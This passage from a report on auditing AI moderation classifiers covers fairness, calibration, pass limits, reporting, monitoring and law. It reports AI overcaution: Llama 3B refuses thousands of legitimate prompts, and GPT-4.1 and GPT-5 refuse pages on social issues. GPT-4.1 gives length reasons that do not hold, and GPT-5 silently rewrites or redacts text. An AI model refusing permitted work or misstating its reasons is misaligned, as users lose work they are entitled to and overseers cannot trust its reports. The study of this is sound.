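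HALF also shows that refusals can lower a fairness score. Llama 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts in a dataset about stress, including legitimate ones that mentioned teenagers, and the empty answers counted as low fairness. Unequal refusals can be unfair, but they need a different remedy from biased answers, so a single score that combines the two is a poor guide to fixing either.

A moderation audit could borrow the idea of severity on a smaller scale. Missing a threat against a group is worse than missing a mild insult, so the audit could give threats more weight when calculating recall and also publish the unweighted figure. Extending the method to average fairness, calibration and ideological consistency into one score would be a mistake, because a classifier that never flags anything could get the maximum score.

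### Coverage of the three properties

The table compares the main proposals by what they measure. "Certainty" means a study uses the model's confidence without testing whether it is calibrated.

| Work | System | Fairness | Calibration | Ideological consistency | Interaction examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaganapathy and Nasim | Hate-speech detection with personas | Targeted groups | Stated confidence | Framing | Accuracy and resistance to personas |
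| Wang and Song | Hate-speech detection | Swapped target groups | Stated confidence | No | Whether low confidence reveals unequal errors |
| *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* | Trained toxicity classifiers | Ranking and error gaps | Within groups | No | Effects of training on both |
| *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* | Models judging answers | Position, length and model family | Within groups | No | Defines bias as miscalibration |
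| Wang and colleagues | Pronoun questions | Gender pairs | Certainty | No | Correctness and certainty |
| *Are you sure?* | Hate-speech detection | Annotator groups | Certainty | No | Uncertainty and F1 |
| Civelli and colleagues | Hate-speech detection with personas | Political targets | No | Framing and targets | Persona and target |
| Korver and colleagues | Written answers | Liberals and conservatives | No | Framing and targets | Correlations between measures |
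| HELM | Many tasks | Yes | Yes | No | Scores side by side |
| Mekky and colleagues | Nine kinds of use | Weighted by harm | No | No | Fairness and accuracy |
| Mökander and colleagues | Audit procedure | No measurements | No measurements | No measurements | Links between audit layers |

Apart from Selvaganapathy and Nasim's, none of these proposals measures both calibration and political framing. A classifier could do well on most of them and still become overconfident about attacks on one party when an operator changes the prompt. An operator who uses confidence to choose posts for review would then send reviewers fewer of the classifier's mistakes about those attacks.

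An auditor could test for this with existing statistical methods. They could take matched posts about opposed parties, have the model classify each one under two political framings, as Korver and colleagues did with their profiles, and record a confidence with every verdict, as Wang and Song did. They could then use the same answers to measure error rates, calibration and changed verdicts for each combination of target and framing. The hardest part would be finding enough posts that people from both parties agree are comparable.

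## From measurements to a decision, a report and a repeat audit

An audit that measures every combination of target and framing produces dozens of numbers, and the operator still has to decide whether to use the classifier.

### A single score, separate limits or a table

One way to decide is to turn each result into a score, average the scores and set a pass mark. Suppose an auditor scores two classifiers by subtracting each gap or error, in percentage points, from 100:

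| | Classifier A | Score | Classifier B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall gap between religious groups | 2 points | 98 | 10 points | 90 |
| Calibration error | 2 points | 98 | 9 points | 91 |
| Recall gap between left and right targets | 24 points | 76 | 11 points | 89 |
| **Average** | | **90.7** | | **90.0** |

With a pass mark of 90, both classifiers pass and A ranks first, even though A might catch 85% of attacks on the left and only 61% of attacks on the right. Doubling the weight of the political gap lowers A to 87.0 and B to 89.8, so the ranking reverses and both fail. Other weights would only change which failures a passing score can hide. With equal weights and a pass mark of 90, a classifier with perfect scores on two properties can fall 30 points short on the third and still pass.

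A separate limit for each property prevents this. If no gap or error may exceed 12 points, A fails and B passes. The operator also needs a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate, since small gaps alone don't make a classifier useful.

Limits have to allow for chance, since B's measured political gap of 11 points could really be 13. A classifier should pass only if the whole confidence interval is within the limit and fail if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, the result is undecided. Counting undecided results as passes would make small audits easier to pass, because they have the widest intervals.

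This rule is hard to satisfy when there are many limits. Suppose an auditor tests ten independent gaps, with enough posts for an 80% chance of showing that each gap is within its limit. A classifier with no real gaps would pass all ten tests only about 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,100 acceptable posts per group, compared with 620 in the earlier example of a 5-point limit.

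A table without an overall score shows every result, and it lets a gaming forum and a political news site weigh the same results differently. But an operator who sees the table before choosing a standard can decide that the worst result doesn't matter. It is probably best for the operator to set limits before seeing the results, accept only a classifier that meets them all, and publish the full table. A weighted score is then useful only for choosing between classifiers that meet every limit.

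### Tying limits to the cost of errors

The same limit on the gap between groups can allow very different amounts of harm, depending on which error rate it applies to. Suppose a platform has a million posts a month about one group, and 2% of them are hateful. A 5-point drop in recall leaves another 1,000 hateful posts online, while a 5-point rise in the false positive rate removes another 49,000 acceptable ones. If the operator considers a missed hateful post as bad as five wrong removals, a 5-point limit on the recall gap corresponds to a limit of about 0.5 points on the false positive gap. Detecting a gap that small, such as between false positive rates of 1.0% and 1.5%, takes about 7,700 acceptable posts per group.

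The operator can check whether it believes its own cost ratio, because the ratio also implies a threshold. If the probabilities are calibrated, removing a post is worthwhile when its probability of being hateful exceeds:

$$t = \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{wrong}}$ is how bad a wrong removal is, and $C_{\text{missed}}$ is how bad a missed hateful post is. If a miss is five times as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold is 0.17, which means removing posts even when they are 83% likely to be acceptable. An operator unwilling to do that doesn't consider a miss five times as bad. One that uses a threshold of 0.7 is treating a wrong removal as 2.3 times as bad as a miss.

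An operator can use the same kind of count to set calibration limits. If software acts on 100,000 verdicts a month without review, each percentage point of overconfidence adds 1,000 mistakes a month that the operator didn't plan for. Limits on political gaps are harder to set this way, because these gaps also reduce trust in a platform that has promised to apply one set of rules to everyone. Such a platform may reasonably choose a stricter limit than the number of affected posts alone would justify.

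People who receive abuse and people whose posts are removed will probably disagree about how harmful each kind of error is, and the operator suffers little from either. The operator should therefore publish the ratio it chose and set the limits before testing. For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU AI Act requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (European Commission, *Article 9*).

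### A report that someone else can repeat

| Part of the report | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Exact model version, access route, full prompt with policy text and any persona, settings, threshold, confidence correction and test dates |
| Test posts | Source, sampling method and share that are hateful |
| Reference labels | Annotators' instructions and relevant backgrounds, every individual vote and the rule for combining votes |
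| Groups | How the auditor assigned posts to groups, the size of each group and the number of posts with no known group |
| Refusals | Number for each group and framing, the method for detecting them and the operator's rule for handling them |
| Limits | Each limit, the reason for it and the date the auditor fixed it |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, the correction for multiple comparisons and the disagreement between identical runs |

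The results then need one row for each combination of group and framing, or 20 rows for ten groups under two framings. Each row gives the numbers of hateful and acceptable posts, recall, the false positive rate and the calibration of flagged and cleared posts, with intervals. The share of verdicts that changed between two framings needs only one figure per group.

New York City's rules for hiring tools offer a good model for reporting gaps in the data. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the published summary to give the number of people whose group is unknown. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still justify the exclusion and give the group's size and selection rate.

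A file with every verdict, confidence and refusal is more useful than a summary, because readers can recalculate the results with a different threshold. Publishing the posts themselves lets developers train on them, so an auditor who plans to repeat the audit should keep some labelled posts private.

### Matching remedies to findings

| Finding | Remedy | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Too many misses or too many wrong flags | Change the threshold | Error rates, precision and changed verdicts for every group and framing, and confidence in the verdicts |
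| Acceptable verdicts with unreliable confidence | Recalibrate | Calibration within each group, the number of posts sent to reviewers and error rates if any verdicts changed |
| Verdicts that depend on a persona or an unclear policy | Change the prompt | Everything |
| Mistakes mostly at low confidence | Send those posts to people | Error rates of the classifier and reviewers together, for every group |
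| Limits still not met | Withdraw the classifier | The system that replaces it |

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to make, but it takes the most work to check because thresholds and confidence corrections depend on the prompt and have to be rechecked. Human review requires less retesting of the classifier, but reviewers also make mistakes and may defer to the classifier's verdict if they can see it. The auditor should therefore measure the final decisions on posts, after any human review.

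An operator can withdraw a classifier from some uses and keep it for others. If it wrongly flags many posts in one dialect, the operator can stop automatic removals for that dialect and still use the scores to decide which posts reviewers read first. If nothing replaces the classifier, the operator should estimate how much more abuse will stay online.

The retest needs fresh posts. Suppose an operator tries 20 prompts, all with a true gap of 5 points, and measures each on a separate sample of 680 acceptable posts per group. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will average about 1.7 points, purely by chance. Using the same posts for all 20 prompts usually reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

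### Repeating the audit as models change

A classifier that passes an audit can change later even if the operator does nothing. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system to detect such changes in models' refusals. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and kept the text fixed. Every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat the pages and counted the refusals. An auditor could use the same design to track a classifier's verdicts, although this study didn't test how the models classify posts.

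In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The researchers think this confirms OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less. However, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. If those shares apply to the September figures, both models refused a little over 1% of pages for other reasons. Most of the drop may therefore have little to do with social issues. But the stated reasons are unreliable, since GPT-4.1 called a page on the persecution of Uyghurs too long, yet repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

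GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures, especially Joe Biden. GPT-5's refusals were more often about politics and government, religion, and the social effects of technology, and they more often cited content policy, unverified claims or legal risk. GPT-5 also sometimes rewrote or redacted a text without openly refusing. The refusal rates don't count these cases, so they may overstate how much more compliant GPT-5 is.

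Some refusal rates changed without any announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%. Each topic had only about ten pages, and the abortion increase came from two newly refused pages. Both shifts coincided with political news, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge they can only speculate about the cause.

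They then sent GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular runs had never recorded a refusal for that page. This is strong evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing pages about abortion by then. But they had no set of 100 runs from before the change, so they couldn't measure how much the refusal rate rose. An auditor who monitors a classifier should therefore run some items repeatedly from the start of monitoring, rather than wait until something looks suspicious.

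A moderation audit needs two sets of posts for monitoring. A fixed set shows whether the system has changed. The auditor also needs a regular sample of newly labelled posts, because the fixed set won't show whether the classifier is missing new slurs and coded insults. The auditor should repeat the full audit after any planned change of model, prompt or threshold, and after any clear shift in results on the fixed set.

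### Lessons from the closure of Perspective API

Perspective API, the free toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, closes on December 31, 2026. Fasching and Lelkes's comparison of seven systems included it, as did the 2024 audit of commercial moderation services. Nobody will be able to repeat those parts of the studies after it closes. HELM's toxicity benchmark also relied on Perspective's scores.

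The scores were unstable well before the closure. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without giving users fixed versions. In an earlier test, researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a newer version of the model. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM's benchmark, even though their outputs were the same.

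Users also lacked information that an audit would need. The documentation didn't mention that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text. Jigsaw had adjusted the scores to a dataset that was half toxic, so the scores weren't calibrated for real platforms. Researchers could measure the service's bias against African American English, but couldn't trace its cause because Jigsaw hadn't documented who the annotators were.

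Developers used Perspective to label data, filter language models' training text and grade the finished models. An error in the filter could therefore look like a correct answer in the test. An auditor's reference labels should come from a source that had no part in building the classifier.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, with record identifiers in place of the texts. Researchers can use this archive to check old results or compare a new classifier with Perspective, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored a new text, or an old one with a different group's name swapped in.

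The paper sets out ten requirements for a replacement, including fixed versions, a clear statement of what the tool measures and funding from more than one source. It finds no available classifier that meets even the first two of these. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. Users can save and rerun open models that take a written policy, but only if they also keep the exact prompt. This position paper doesn't test any replacements, and it acknowledges that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors did.

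An operator that depends on a commercial model can protect itself with a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of model changes and enough time to run the old and new versions on the same posts. Auditors should use measuring tools they can store and run themselves.

### What the law requires in late 2026

New York City's hiring law, the EU AI Act and US federal procurement policy each cover part of what a joint audit would measure.

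Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. DCWP's rule requires the auditor to calculate the selection ratio described earlier for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer who interviews only the top tenth of applicants could therefore select groups at very different rates without the audit showing it.

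*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the law's audits measure only disparate impact, or differences in selection rates, by race and gender. They don't need to include error rates, calibration or ideological consistency. The required ratios can be based on very few people. In one of DCWP's own examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths mark. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.90.

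In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Illinois has taken a different approach, and since January 1, 2026 has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for these decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

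The EU AI Act will require more once its duties for high-risk AI begin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary moderation of posts, so most hate-speech classifiers fall outside these duties, though the largest platforms still face the DSA audits described earlier. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

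When the duties apply, providers will have to look for and correct bias in their data. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system's instructions to give its performance for specific groups "when appropriate", a condition that is open to interpretation. *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, consistent performance throughout the system's life and a declaration of the accuracy measures used. The Act covers fairness in general terms, but these articles don't mention calibration or political framing. An auditor could argue that a classifier whose verdicts change with a persona isn't performing consistently, but the text doesn't settle this.

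Technical standards do not yet fill in the details either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the official standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. Providers will also need a plan for monitoring systems after sale. The Commission's guidance on that plan is due by September 2, 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

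Since July 2026, a change in the law has helped auditors by allowing companies that supply or use any AI system to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. Companies don't have to do this, but those that do must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and they can't pass the sensitive data to other parties. An outside auditor may therefore have to send the company a test to run and rely on the results it returns.

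In July 2025, as Dai and colleagues note, the Trump administration announced that the US government would contract only for language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Ideological neutrality overlaps with ideological consistency, and truth-seeking might be taken to include honesty about uncertainty, which is close to calibration. Neither term covers unequal error rates between ethnic or religious groups, and neither specifies a measurement. An agency buying a classifier could make neutrality testable by stating in the contract which prompts must produce the same verdicts, which political targets must get comparable treatment and how large a gap it will accept.
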